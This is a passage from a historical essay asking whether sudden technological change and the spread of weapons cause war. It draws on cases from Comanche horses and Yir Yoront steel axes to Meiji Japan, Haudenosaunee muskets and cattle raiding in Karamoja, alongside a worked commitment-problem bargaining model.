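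Comanche ancestors may therefore have known horses for sixty years or more before they invaded the southern Plains. If so, their mastery of mounted life "within a generation" of arriving there would reflect how quickly they adapted to new country and large herds rather than to the animal itself. But the bones cannot show how many horses people had. A few horses may have changed little until herds grew, just as Ngāpuhi's first muskets had little effect, and the revolt of 1680 may still have rapidly increased the number of horses.

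The environmental part of Hämäläinen's argument does not depend on a sudden start. Bison became scarce in Texas about a century after the Comanches arrived, so the damage built up over several generations who had grown up with horses.

### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

A technology can also upset rank and trade without starting a war. *Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians* (Sharp 1952) describes the effects of missionaries giving steel axes to the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. Lauriston Sharp, an anthropologist, had lived among them in the 1930s. Only men had owned stone axes, and they got the heads from trading partners, often at large yearly gatherings. Women and younger people had to ask older men to lend them an axe, and each loan confirmed the older men's authority over them.

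The missionaries handed steel axes directly to young men, women and even children. An old man with only a stone axe might now have to borrow a steel one from his wife or son. Trading partners mattered less, so people lost interest in the yearly gatherings, and theft and trespass began.

Sharp predicted that confusion over the steel axe would destroy the Yir Yoront belief system and then the culture. The Yir Yoront believed that mythical ancestors had fixed the order of the world and assigned everything in it to one clan or another as a totem, but the steel axe had no place in these myths. As an axe it belonged with the clan that owned the stone axe, but as a white man's object it belonged with the clan of ghosts and corpses. Sharp admitted that nobody could separate the effects of the axe from those of other changes at the time.

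The steel axe was barely a capability jump. People used it for little beyond what they had done with the stone one, and Sharp found no practical gain in their standard of living. The trouble came because missionaries handed out the axes themselves, bypassing the men who had controlled the supply. The new axe neither required more land nor made it easier to take any, which helps to explain the absence of war.

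Sharp's prediction failed. In *Goods and Gods*, the anthropologist John Taylor describes his fieldwork from 1968 at Edward River, a former mission settlement that included some Yir Yoront and many of the neighbours Sharp had also studied. People there could still name their totems, and men still owned the axes and lent them to women. They had changed their myths to include white people. In one story, a fire in a large hut created the different races, and white people were those who jumped out first, unburnt. The community had also combined Christian burial, Torres Strait Islander dancing and its own mourning customs into a new ceremony for reopening a dead person's house.

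John Taylor traces the mistake partly to Sharp's assumption that one clan's list of more than 220 totems was typical. If every clan had owned that many, the system would have covered nearly everything in the world and left no room for anything new. Taylor could not find lists of similar length elsewhere. He thinks the anxiety Sharp saw was a passing worry about how to get a regular supply of European goods, and that people solved the problem by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission. People can revise a myth easily, but a tribe short of winter grass has to find more land or keep fewer animals.

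Even so, by 1988 the community was in serious trouble, with widespread alcohol abuse, rape and fights that often ended in killings, and it had failed to gain control of its own affairs. John Taylor (1984) had found in his thesis, *Of Acts and Axes*, that the people of Edward River had kept their beliefs and family ties but still depended on outside managers to run the settlement.

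## Does the speed of change itself cause conflict?

Guns, horses and steel axes all reached people who had little time to prepare for them. Some scholars blame much of the resulting damage on this lack of time, because laws, customs and governments change slowly. Others think a capable state can absorb even very rapid change, so pace matters less than the quality of the government. If pace is the main cause, countries that change slowly should see less fighting than those that change quickly. Japan and China are a good test, because both came under Western pressure in the mid-nineteenth century and Japan changed much faster.

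### Why institutions may fall behind

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in the 1920s for the unsettled period before laws and institutions adjust to new inventions. He expected inventions to accumulate at a growing rate, since each new one can combine with all the existing ones (Society for the History of Technology, *William Fielding Ogburn*).

One of Ogburn's examples of lag was compensation for workers hurt by machines. Germany had a scheme by 1884, but American states took decades longer to adopt one, even though they knew about it. Part of the delay came from most state legislatures meeting only every two years. Another part was a dispute over cost, because workers needed the law but other people would have to pay for it.

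A lag does not have to lead to violence, either. Ogburn thought the Hopi of Arizona had probably built their villages on steep mesas as a defence against raids. Half a century after the raids ended, women were still carrying water up the cliffs, which was exhausting but did not lead to war.

Ogburn admitted that it is hard to show that an institution suits its conditions at one time but not at another. If the only sign of a lag is the trouble it is supposed to explain, the argument is circular. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finds Ogburn's theory unsound, partly because it presumes that the parts of a culture normally fit together. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* suggests that the theory stayed popular because it let social scientists take sides on public issues while appearing neutral.

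The economic historian Karl Polanyi made a stronger case in 1944 by describing a government that changed the pace. From the 1490s English landlords fenced off open fields and common land, often to graze sheep, and many villagers lost their living. The Crown tried to stop them for about 150 years and failed. Polanyi argued that the effort had still slowed enclosure, giving displaced people time to find other work, for example in the growing wool industry, though nineteenth-century historians had dismissed it as useless. He thought the rate of change can matter as much as its direction, and that governments often have more control over the rate. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* suggests that even defenders of free markets can learn from him that economic and social life depend on each other.

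But slowing enclosure also caused conflict. Kett's Rebellion ended in 1549 with several thousand peasants killed. The landlords' party then brought down Protector Somerset, the head of the government, who had encouraged the peasants' complaints. In the next century the Crown used the enclosure laws against the gentry, which added to the quarrels that came before the English Civil War.

The cases already described are also mixed. The sweet potato changed Enga life slowly but still led to severe wars, while the Comanches took to horses quickly and prospered for about a century.

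### Why a group that is losing power may attack

Political scientists have a more precise account of how speed could cause war, and it does not depend on slow customs. War destroys lives and goods, so two rivals would usually both be better off agreeing beforehand to a division close to what they expect from fighting. In 1995 James Fearon explained why they sometimes fail to agree. One reason is that each side hides its true strength and bluffs. Another is the commitment problem, which Māori tribes faced with Ngāpuhi.

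Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that bluffing explains long wars poorly, because fighters learn a great deal about each other in the first few years. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He traces several kinds of commitment problem to the same source, a large and rapid shift in power.

To see why speed matters, suppose two groups dispute land that yields 1 unit of crops a year. Both value each year's yield at 0.9 times the previous year's, so owning the land forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war costs each side 1 unit, and the winner keeps all the land. The defender has a 0.7 chance of winning today, but the challenger is buying guns, and from next year on the defender's chance will be 0.3.

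If the defender fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, it gets at most the whole harvest this year, worth 1. From next year the challenger could get 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 by fighting, so the defender would not believe a promise to accept less. That leaves the defender at most 10 − 6 = 4, which is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 today. The best believable peace is therefore worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, which is less than 6, so the defender attacks.

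War leaves both sides worse off than a peaceful deal could. It gives the defender 6 and the challenger 2, a total of 8, while peace would leave 10 to share. The challenger would promise the defender 7 to avoid the war, but the defender could not trust it to keep the promise once the challenger was stronger.

If the defender's chance of winning falls only to 0.66, the challenger could get 0.34 × 10 − 1 = 2.4 by fighting next year. That leaves up to 7.6 for the defender, worth 6.84 today, so peace can be worth up to 7.84 to the defender and the two sides can make a deal.

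The same total loss of power can also lead to different outcomes at different speeds. Suppose the defender's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in equal yearly steps. The challenger can offer at most the whole harvest until the shift ends and a share worth 4 after that. This offer is worth less to the defender than fighting if the shift takes three years (5.63), but more if it takes four (6.06).

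| Fall in the defender's chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Best believable peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.3 in one year | 6 | 4.6 | War |
| 0.7 to 0.3 over three years | 6 | 5.63 | War |
| 0.7 to 0.3 over four years | 6 | 6.06 | Peace is possible |
| 0.7 to 0.66 in one year, then no change | 6 | 7.84 | Peace is possible |

Powell's rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the surplus is 2, their combined losses from a war. In the one-year case, fighting is worth 2 to the challenger now and 6 next year, or 5.4 in today's terms, so its power grows by 3.4. In the mild case its power grows by only 0.16. The rule also implies that a smaller shift in power can cause war when the losses from fighting are smaller, because peace then saves less.

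A bargain can also shift power itself. Fearon showed that a state may safely give up land bit by bit if each piece makes its rival only slightly stronger. If one piece contains a mountain pass that greatly helps the rival's army, the state may prefer to fight for it. Powell finds that when war destroys a fixed share of what the two sides are fighting over, a concession leads to war only if it would cause a fairly large jump in the rival's power.

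The example assumes that war is decisive, so the winner never has to fight again, and that nobody can enforce a promise. Neither assumption always holds. Ngāti Whātua beat Ngāpuhi at Moremonui, but Ngāpuhi came back with more guns. If victory only delays a rival, attacking early gains much less. And if a court, a king or a network of relatives can punish a broken promise, the challenger can offer a better deal and the defender can believe it.

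Critics also ask why the two sides would not bargain over the cause of the shift, for example by agreeing that the challenger will buy fewer guns. But it is hard to check that the challenger has kept its word, and a group that gives up its guns may become the weaker side itself. The reasoning applies to any rapid shift in power, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends it to states racing to build superintelligent AI. The reasoning is easier to test against past wars, though.

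### How Japan changed within ten years

Japan had no national army or treasury when American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that it open to trade. The shogun, its military ruler, directly governed only about 15 percent of the country, according to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018). Some 260 lords ran the rest as separate domains with their own armies, taxes and laws. Western ships later bombarded Satsuma and Chōshū, two powerful southern domains that had clashed with foreigners. By the 1860s leaders on all sides agreed that Japan needed radical reform.

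The civil war that followed fits the commitment problem well. In 1866 and 1867 the shogunate planned to centralise power and modernise. The historian W. G. Beasley, quoted by Koyama and colleagues, wrote that Satsuma and Chōshū feared "they must act quickly or lose their chance." The two domains and their allies defeated the shogunate in 1868 and formed a government under the Meiji emperor.

The war could have been much worse. Meiji University's *The idiosyncrasy of samurai made Meiji Ishin an unparalleled historical event* puts the dead at 12,000. It credits the last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, for withdrawing after the first battle even though some of his commanders had a promising plan to stop the enemy at Hakone, on the road to his capital. The model can suggest why Satsuma and Chōshū attacked when they did, but it cannot predict a choice like Yoshinobu's.

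The new government then abolished most of the old order within ten years. In 1871 it replaced the domains with prefectures under central control. *Exploring Japanese History*, an article on the website Nippon.com, reports that three domains assembled 8,000 soldiers in Tokyo before the announcement on 29 August. Many lords had little reason to resist. Some small domains that could no longer pay their samurai, or hereditary warriors, had asked for abolition, as had a few larger domains that wanted a unified state.

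Conscription then took away the samurai's military role. Samurai Archives' *Meiji period*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes the conscription system of 1872–73, which gave Japan its first citizen army. The government could now call up commoners and no longer needed hereditary warriors, but it was still paying them. Samurai Archives reports that their stipends consumed as much as half of the state's revenue.

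The government ended the samurai's stipends in stages. From December 1873, samurai with small stipends could exchange them for a payment, half in cash and half in government certificates, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend(300Yen)*. The government extended the offer to all samurai in 1874 and made the exchange compulsory in 1876.

Under the final terms reported in *Samurai disestablished*, people with stipends of 1,000 yen or more a year received bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years' income at 5 percent interest, which would have paid them 25 to 38 percent of their old income each year. Those with smaller stipends received bonds worth up to 14 years' income at no more than 7 percent, which would have paid at most 98 percent. The richest lost the largest share of their income, while the poorest kept most of theirs, though it was often already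 small.

Both commoners and samurai revolted. In 1873 and 1874 peasants rose against the new land tax, compulsory schooling and conscription. In some places a rumour spread that the government was sending people's blood along the new telegraph lines to foreigners who drank it. Koyama and colleagues report that some uprisings of the 1870s involved as many as 100,000 farmers. The government crushed the uprisings and often executed the leaders, but it also cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of the land's value in 1877 and reduced compulsory schooling from eight years to three in 1880.

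The last and largest samurai revolt began in Satsuma in 1877 under Saigō Takamori, who had helped found the new government. Samurai Archives' *Satsuma Rebellion* describes roughly 15,000 former samurai fighting about 100,000 government troops. Koyama and colleagues put the number of rebels at 80,000, which is probably much too high. About 15,000 people died in the war, according to the Meiji University article.

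The two civil wars together killed about 27,000 people in a country of more than 30 million, or fewer than one person in a thousand. *Japan's Meiji Revolution in Comparative Perspective* (Mitani, 2019) gives a total of about 30,000 and contrasts it with 1,550,000 for the French Revolution. That comparison overstates the difference, because 1,150,000 of the French deaths occurred in foreign wars, while the Japanese total stops before Japan's foreign wars began. Even so, the 400,000 deaths inside France were more than thirteen times the Japanese total.

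### Was the change really so sudden?

Japan's experience counts against the idea that rapid change must lead to a long war. It is less clear evidence that a strong state can absorb any pace of change, because much of the preparation took place before 1868.

Mitani describes the change in Japan as slow until 1868, while leaders worked towards a consensus, and very rapid in 1871. The French revolutionaries seized the Church's property in their first year, whereas the Japanese redistributed property and status last, after about ten years of negotiation. By then the government had an army, and the lords had largely accepted that the old system was finished.

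Suntory Foundation's *Reexamining Japan in Global Context* recounts the nineteenth-century writer Fukuzawa Yukichi's view that resentment of hereditary rank had been growing since the early 1800s, and that many samurai wanted the old order to end well before foreign ships arrived and made that possible. Japan's merchants already used forward contracts and money exchange, and its craftsmen were skilled enough to move into modern industry, so ordinary people's working lives changed less abruptly than the law did.

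The leaders' interests also help explain why so many samurai accepted the end of their class. The Meiji University article credits the leaders' Confucian ethics, which warned rulers against seeking personal gain. But it also notes that Saigō and his colleague Ōkubo Toshimichi came from low-ranking families and could never have reached the top posts under the old rules. Abolishing hereditary rank removed an obstacle to the careers of men like them.

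The commitment problem explains the revolt of 1877 less well than the war of 1868. If samurai had foreseen how strong a conscript army would become, their best chance would have been to rise together around 1873. Instead they revolted separately in different regions, and by the time of the largest revolt the government had far more troops. Some may have underestimated the new army, since they had good reason to look down on peasant soldiers. The bonds also gave samurai a reason not to fight, although the bonds would lose value if the government broke its promise.

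### Why slower change did not protect China

China changed much more slowly than Japan and suffered far more violence. Britain defeated it in the Opium War of 1839–42, and the Taiping Rebellion, a religious uprising that spread across the south from 1850 to 1864, killed at least 20 million people by common estimates. From 1861 the Qing dynasty tried to catch up through the Self-Strengthening Movement. Officials built arsenals, shipyards and naval academies, opened mines and set up schools to translate Western science, but they changed little in landholding, education or government.

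Even these limited reforms faced strong resistance. Conservative officials denounced the reformers as traitors, and crowds attacked missionaries. The country's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line at Wusong, met with unrest and was torn down in 1877. Japan then defeated China in 1894–95 and took Taiwan and a large payment.

The Taiping war is not evidence that slow reform causes violence, because it began eleven years before the reforms did. The war also shaped the reforms. To defeat the rebels, the court let provincial leaders raise armies and collect a new tax on goods in transit, and these leaders kept much of this power afterwards. Provincial officials were responsible for several of the best-known reforms, including the Jiangnan Arsenal and the Fuzhou Shipyard.

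The Qing dynasty fell soon after it finally began to reform quickly. From 1901 the court announced changes to government, education and the army much like Japan's, including new provincial assemblies. After a mutiny at Wuchang in 1911, the assemblies helped lead their provinces to independence, and from 1916 to 1928 provincial strongmen fought one another. This is some of the best evidence that rapid change is dangerous for a weak state, though the Qing had already lost so much authority that slower reform might not have saved it.

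### The argument from size, and its critics

Koyama and colleagues attribute the difference between the two countries to their size. In their model a country is a line, and a government's strength fades with distance from its base. If enemies threaten only one end, a single government near that end works best. China's main threat had long come from the northern steppe, and its capital, Beijing, was near the northern border. In the nineteenth century threats came from two sides, as European navies arrived by sea and Russia advanced by land. In 1858 Russia took 600,000 square kilometres of Chinese territory.

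When threats come from two sides, a small country gains by pooling its money under one government, which can reach both ends. A large country would need an enormously strong central government to do the same, so it makes more sense to let regional authorities defend each side. But reform needs officials everywhere, including inland, to survey land and overcome local opposition. A small country's government already has this reach because of its defences. A large country would have to fund officials in the interior beyond those it needs for defence, and leaders unsure of the benefits will disagree about whether to reform at all.

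In the paper's numerical example, Japan has a length of 2 and China a length of 18. Each half of Japan earns 10 and has fixed costs of 10, so it has no surplus even before any enemy appears. Two separate Japanese governments run out of money once the threats on both sides pass 1.6, while a single government survives until they reach 6.8. China's central government fails once the new threat by sea passes 1.6. The values are chosen for clarity, so the example illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

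Some historical evidence supports Koyama and colleagues. In 1876 Japan's finance ministry took over the prefectures' surplus revenue, while China's provinces kept much of theirs. They also cite the ninth century, when Viking raids helped to unite small Anglo-Saxon England, while attacks from several directions helped to break up the large Carolingian empire.

The economic historian Peer Vries gives more weight to intentions, arguing that Japan did well partly because its state wanted to develop the country. A supporter of the size explanation, reviewing Vries's book *Averting a Great Divergence*, replies that individual Chinese policymakers, such as Li Hongzhang, wanted development too. This is a fair point, but Li had rivals at court who did not want it, so it matters whether the people who wanted reform were in charge.

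Bet On It's *The Underbelly of State Capacity*, a blog post about related work by Koyama and Noel Johnson, makes a more basic objection. The fact that China did not centralise does not show that it was unable to, because governments fail to do many things that are within their power. The 2018 model partly meets this objection, because in it Chinese leaders could reform but might reasonably doubt that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. It is still hard to tell a government that cannot reform from one that chooses not to.

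The blogger Pseudoerasmus (2014), in *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, notes that the rulers of Egypt, Iran and the Ottoman Empire also tried to modernise, but only Japan transformed its institutions and achieved sustained growth. Koyama and colleagues can explain the Ottoman failure by size, but Egypt's is harder to explain that way because nearly everyone there lives along one river. Size was also not Japan's only advantage, since it had higher taxes than China before 1850 and a ruling class with a shared background.

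State strength also affects the speed of reform and the amount of violence. The Meiji government's strength largely explains why it could abolish the samurai class in a few years and defeat the samurai who rebelled in 1877. Its success therefore does not show that rapid change would be safe in a country with a weak government. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that rapid change is most dangerous when it shifts power between groups and no authority can make them keep a bargain.

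### Japan's wars abroad

The new government became that authority within Japan, but there was none between Japan and its neighbours, and Japan's rapid rise led to a series of wars. The Meiji University article acknowledges that the Restoration can be seen as the starting point of Japan's invasion of Asia.

Conflict at home was linked to expansion abroad from the beginning. In 1873 Saigō left the government after his colleagues rejected his plan to go to Korea as an envoy, a mission he expected to provoke a war. The next year the government sent an expedition to Taiwan, partly to satisfy restless samurai. In 1894–95 Japan fought China for influence in Korea and gained its first large colony, Taiwan.

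Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 comes closest to the worked example. Russia was still completing its railway to the Pacific, which would let it send troops east much faster. The two countries had been negotiating over Korea and Manchuria, but Japan could not count on Russia to respect a deal once the line was finished. Japan attacked while it still had the advantage, and roughly 80,000 Japanese died in the war. Unlike in the model, victory did not settle matters for good. Japan annexed Korea in 1910, seized Manchuria in 1931 and in 1937 began a full-scale war against China that killed more than ten million Chinese by most estimates.

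How much of this followed from the speed of the Meiji reforms is debatable. The invasion of 1937 came sixty years after the Satsuma Rebellion, and later leaders had many chances to choose differently. But industry and the conscript army made the conquests possible, and a total of 30,000 deaths covers only the years of change within Japan, leaving out the people killed in those conquests.

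## Does an even spread of weapons bring peace?

Rivals with no ruler above them, such as Japan and its neighbours, may keep the peace if each is strong enough to deter attack. On this view, fighting should fade soon after the last major rival arms itself, as Belich believes it did in New Zealand. Others think guns make every quarrel deadlier, so deaths should rise as guns spread and fall only when guns or ammunition run short. Still others agree with the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes that peace needs one authority holding most of the force. If they are right, deaths should fall after a conquest or disarmament campaign, as in Tokugawa Japan, and rise again if the authority weakens.

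New Zealand is a poor case for telling these predictions apart, because tribes there were tired of fighting by the time guns were evenly spread. Two longer cases are more useful. In northeastern North America, peoples with muskets made a general peace in 1701, after some sixty years of war. In Karamoja, in northeastern Uganda, herders looted thousands of automatic rifles in 1979, and killing remained high for about thirty years.

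### How the Haudenosaunee got guns first

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, were a league of five nations in what is now upstate New York: the Mohawks, Oneidas, Onondagas, Cayugas and Senecas. They had long fought "mourning wars" to replace their dead. They usually adopted captured women and children and tortured captured men to death.

In 1609 the French explorer Samuel de Champlain helped the Mohawks' enemies win a battle by shooting several Mohawk chiefs. Many historians have treated this as the moment when guns transformed the region. In *Thundersticks*, a 2016 history of firearms among Native Americans, Silverman argues that the arms race began a generation later, when Haudenosaunee gunmen started to threaten their neighbours.

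The guns had to improve first. A matchlock took a trained user twenty to thirty seconds to load, and its burning wick gave away ambushes and worked badly in the rain. The Dutch flintlocks of the 1630s made their own sparks and needed no wick. The Dutch were Europe's main arms exporters, and in 1624 they had built a trading post near modern Albany, next to Mohawk country. In the winter of 1634–35, crowds in one Haudenosaunee town after another shouted at a Dutch envoy to fire his guns.

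Dutch colonial officials made selling arms punishable by death, but the trade continued. According to Literary Hub's *Indigenous Agency*, traders could not buy enough beaver pelts without guns, powder and musket balls. The Mohawks waylaid Oneidas and Onondagas who tried to cross their land to reach the Dutch. This unequal access caused quarrels but no lasting war within the Iroquois league, whose nations shared a council and settled deaths among themselves with gifts.

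The Wendat, or Huron, a confederacy of farming towns in modern Ontario, had much less protection. They traded with the French, who sold guns mainly to Christian converts. In March 1649 about a thousand Haudenosaunee warriors took two Wendat towns. The Wendat burned the others and fled, and many starved the following winter. Over the next few years the Haudenosaunee also broke up the neighbouring Petun, Neutral and Erie peoples.

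Some of the Eries probably went south and did the same to others. Friedemann's *A book review of “Thundersticks”* quotes Silverman, who traces them to Virginia, where they appeared in 1656 and traded captives for English guns. As the Westos, they raided the Native people of Florida's Spanish missions, most of whom had only bows.

### The peace of 1701

By the middle and later decades of the seventeenth century, arms traders had reached the Haudenosaunee league's rivals in the Chesapeake, New England and the Great Lakes, where the French supplied their own allies. Villages replaced round palisades with straight walls, which gave defenders with guns a clear shot at attackers. French armies burned Haudenosaunee towns and crops several times between 1666 and 1696.

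In the summer of 1701 about 1,300 representatives of some forty nations met in Montreal and made peace. The Haudenosaunee promised to stay neutral in wars between France and England, and the French governor was to mediate later disputes. No single authority held most of the force in the region, so this settlement is the best evidence in either case against the view that peace requires a monopoly on force.

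Silverman attributes the settlement to a growing balance of power and to recognition of how destructive gun warfare had been. *Thundersticks*, a short review in Library Journal, likewise holds that only the arming of their neighbours curtailed Haudenosaunee power. But if those neighbours could answer "musket for musket" by about the 1670s, peace still took another generation. Parity could still explain the peace if the number of guns on each side evened out slowly, but this is hard to test because nobody counted them.

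The peace was also limited. Silverman calls it "something of a détente" and explains that young men who still had to prove themselves as warriors now attacked poorly armed peoples further inland. Within three years Odawa warriors had attacked Haudenosaunee people near a French fort. From 1712 the French, who had mediated the peace, fought the Meskwaki, who had sent a delegation to Montreal.

In the Southeast, parity in guns came too late for most people. Between 1660 and 1720, raiders there captured as many as 50,000 people to sell to colonists, in a cycle much like the one in West Africa. Silverman finds that guns spread fairly evenly within a few decades, so no one group of raiders stayed dominant. By then, war, slavery and smallpox had cut the Native population from about 199,000 in 1685 to 67,000 in 1730.

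Parity even helped start a new war. The Tuscaroras of North Carolina had paid for European goods partly with captives. As their neighbours armed, the Tuscaroras took fewer captives and fell into debt, and they feared that colonists would enslave them or take their land. In September 1711 they and their allies killed 130 colonists in a few days.

A balance based on imported weapons could also disappear quickly. Pratt (2017), in *Guest Review*, describes how Native people in New England began King Philip's War, in the 1670s, with better weapons than the colonists. They lost their chance of winning when New York's governor restricted their weapons supply and French supplies stopped by the winter of 1676.

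### Disease and the fur trade

Smallpox may have killed two-thirds of the Mohawks in 1633 and 1634, reducing them from about 7,700 people to 2,800. Mourners demanded captives to replace the dead, just as the Dutch began to sell flintlocks. Disease therefore helps to explain why the Haudenosaunee fought so much, but it cannot explain why they won, because epidemics also killed perhaps half of the Wendat in the same decade. The difference in guns better explains the Haudenosaunee victory.

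Friedemann suggests that as many Native Americans may have died in gun battles as from smallpox and other diseases. No counts are good enough to support this, and the two causes overlap. Smallpox travelled along the routes of slave raiders and gun traders, and people who were hungry and crowded into forts caught it more easily.

Older histories call these conflicts the Beaver Wars and explain them by competition for furs. That competition is hard to separate from competition for guns. Silverman (2016) points out in *Firearms and the Violent Transformation of Native America* that a people needed guns to defend its hunting grounds and furs to buy guns. The fur trade may also have affected when peace came. By the mid-1690s French merchants had more beaver than they could sell, and in 1696 the Crown closed most of its western posts. Nations on both sides then had less to gain from fighting over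 furs.

Reviewers have mostly praised Silverman's *Thundersticks*. The historian Brian DeLay, quoted on the publisher's page, calls it "the indispensable new work" on its subject. Pratt's review and *Allese Rondade*, in Ohio State University's Origins, focus on how guns made some peoples powerful at others' expense. Neither examines whether the balance of weapons ended the wars, so that part of his argument has had less scrutiny. French attacks, exhaustion, the beaver surplus and parity in weapons all favoured peace around 1700, but the record does not clearly show how much each contributed.

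### Rifles from the Moroto armoury

Cattle are the main wealth of the herding peoples of Karamoja and of Turkana, across the border in Kenya. Raiding is an old custom there. In *Conflict in Karamoja*, a review of a century of evidence, Stites (2022) explains that young men raided to rebuild herds after a drought, pay for marriages and win respect. Elders limited the raids, and custom required warnings and forbade harming women, children or old people.

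Karamoja had guns long before 1979. Traders had exchanged them for ivory since the nineteenth century, but the British sealed off the district in 1921, and raiders went back mainly to spears. Violence rose again when guns returned in the middle of the century, which supports the view that supply matters. By the early 1970s an alliance among the Bokora, Matheniko and Pian groups was also breaking up over unpunished thefts and revenge killings.

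When the dictator Idi Amin fell in 1979, his soldiers abandoned the armoury at Moroto, the region's main town. The Matheniko took its weapons, and the Jie emptied a smaller armoury at Kotido. Estimates of the number of guns taken from Moroto range from about 10,000 to 60,000. *How Turkana and Pokot got caught up in 1970s' arms race*, in Kenya's Nation, gives 15,000 guns and two million rounds of ammunition. Elders remember donkeys carrying away stacks of rifles for days.

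The Matheniko used their first-mover advantage to attack their former allies, the Bokora and then the Pian. People could not safely plant crops or gather wild fruit, and the rains were poor. In the famine of 1980 about half of all children under five died.

Guns had spread well beyond the Matheniko by the 1990s, but this greater parity did not bring peace. People in central and southern Karamoja remembered the 1990s and 2000s as worse than any earlier time. The anthropologist Sandra Gray and colleagues interviewed more than 300 Matheniko and Bokora women and found that raiding was the leading cause of death among adult men in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. In 2008, nearly thirty years after the looting, the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, put the death rate from guns at nearly 60 per 100,000, close to the Enga rate. Among roughly a million people, that would be about 600 deaths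 a year.

Nobody knows how many rifles each group had, so one could argue that the groups were never equally armed. The Gray interviews also show that raids were killing many men in the 1970s, and most of that decade came before the looting. But people in Karamoja were much more evenly armed in the 1990s than in 1980, and the violence did not fall.

In the late 1980s, violence inside Karamoja eased slightly while its raiders attacked farming districts to the west, where a change of government had left nobody to stop them. The number of cattle in two of these areas, Lango and Acholi, fell from about 685,000 to 72,000. Police then closed the border, and the raiders went back to raiding one another. The Haudenosaunee had also raided weaker peoples after making peace with their equals. In both cases, some of the calm among well-armed neighbours may have depended on having weaker people to raid.

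### How elders lost control of the raids

Exactly when raiding became a way to earn cash is disputed, but by the 1980s and 1990s some young men were stealing cattle to sell. They worked in smaller groups, partly to hide from their own communities, and kept the money. Earlier raiders had given some of the cattle to the elders who planned and blessed the raids. People told the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, that raiders also used to slaughter a bull on their return as a mark of respect.

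Young men had two main reasons to obey their elders. They needed a large raiding party, which elders could allow or forbid, and a share of the elders' wealth. Rifles removed the first need, and buyers for stolen cattle removed the second. Many people blame businessmen, politicians and soldiers for organising the raids. The historian Dave Eaton doubts some of these claims because nobody can verify them.

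### Disarmament in Karamoja

The colonial government tried to disarm Karamoja four times between 1945 and 1960, and independent Uganda tried again in 1984, 1987, 2001 and 2006. The 2001 campaign came close to a natural experiment. After three months, when only some communities had handed in their guns, the army moved two brigades away to fight the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group elsewhere in northern Uganda. Raiders attacked the disarmed communities most, and many groups near the Kenyan and Sudanese borders quickly rearmed.

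This is good evidence that unequal arms make attacks more likely, as believers in parity would expect. But the same groups had been fighting for years before the soldiers arrived, so it is not evidence that equal arms stop attacks.

The 2006 campaign lasted three or four years. Soldiers surrounded villages before dawn, ransacked homes and tortured men. They forced herders to keep their animals beside army barracks, where many died. Violence rose at first because people had lost the guns that protected them. Human Rights Watch investigated the abuses in 2007 and interviewed Bokora women who lived in constant fear of raids and spent part of each year earning money in Kampala, the capital.

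By about 2010, however, Karamoja was much safer, and by 2015 large raids were rare. Local people gave much of the credit to disarmament. In 2014 communities agreed that a thief must return twice the number of animals he had stolen, plus one for the trackers or the local peace committee. The rule gave elders back a way to punish young men. It came about four years after security improved, so it cannot have started the peace, but Stites judges it highly effective.

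The peace lasted about ten years. Raids grew again from 2019, and guns came in from Kenya and South Sudan. Stites considers cattle sales, scarce pasture, mining and climate change as possible causes but treats the causes as unclear. Estimates of the death toll vary widely. Police reported about 150 people killed by raiders since November 2020, the government reported 400 deaths, and the Karamoja Development Forum counted 600 between 2019 and July 2021. Local members of parliament claimed more than 3,000 in three years, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, but gave no dates or places. The forum's count averages around 230 deaths a year, well below the level of the 2000s, while the politicians' figure would be above it.

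The army began disarming people again in 2020. The Radio Community's *Uganda’s fight against cattle raiders dividing Karamoja people*, based on fieldwork among the Jie in 2022 and 2023, attributes the end of the four-year wave of raids to a ruthless campaign that relied on informers. It also describes lasting hatred between raiders and the neighbours who informed on them.

Violence in Karamoja has therefore fallen twice after the state took away guns, and it rose again when guns came back. Neither of the other two explanations fits the timing as well. But the state had to keep collecting guns, and its soldiers were often a danger themselves. In 1975 Amin's men massacred about 300 Bokora civilians, reportedly for refusing to wear modern clothes.

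### The position in 2025 and 2026

Stability in Karamoja is real but incomplete. In June 2026 the army's regional commander pointed to new factories, tourism and an airport as benefits of peace (allAfrica, *UPDF 3 Infantry Division Commander Commends Security Stakeholders for Sustaining Peace*, 2026). A month later Uganda's Equal Opportunities Commission warned that cattle theft, land grabbing and insecurity were still holding the region back (Agaba, *Land grabbing, cattle rustling and insecurity still undermine Karamoja's recovery*, 2026). In November a new commander was still organising the recovery of illegal guns and stolen cattle in the south, and he warned against losing "the gains so far made" (allAfrica, *UPDF Moves to Recover Illegal Guns, Curb Cattle Theft in South Karamoja*, 2026).

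Herders on the Kenyan side are less secure. Ekutan reported in *Bandits raid Turkana village, kill three, steal livestock* that raiders killed three people during a government disarmament operation in 2026. Ang'ela describes another raid, in the south of the county, in *Four killed in suspected revenge attack in Turkana*. Leaders in neighbouring West Pokot gave the government two weeks to disarm the bandits on their border. Turkana herders also clashed with raiders from Ethiopia.

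The border weakens any monopoly of force. Uganda can collect rifles in Karamoja, but raiders in Kenya, South Sudan and Ethiopia keep theirs, so disarmed Ugandan herders may want guns again. APaD's *Conflict and Climate Assessment Report* (2025), which covers the whole border region, still names conflict as one of the region's two main challenges.

### When parity can work

Equal totals of weapons matter less than which side is stronger where an attack happens. Suppose two groups of herders each own 500 rifles. If twenty raiders surprise five herders at a watering place, they outnumber the herders four to one and can leave before help comes. Equal totals deter a large battle, which neither side wanted anyway, but they don't deter raids like this one.

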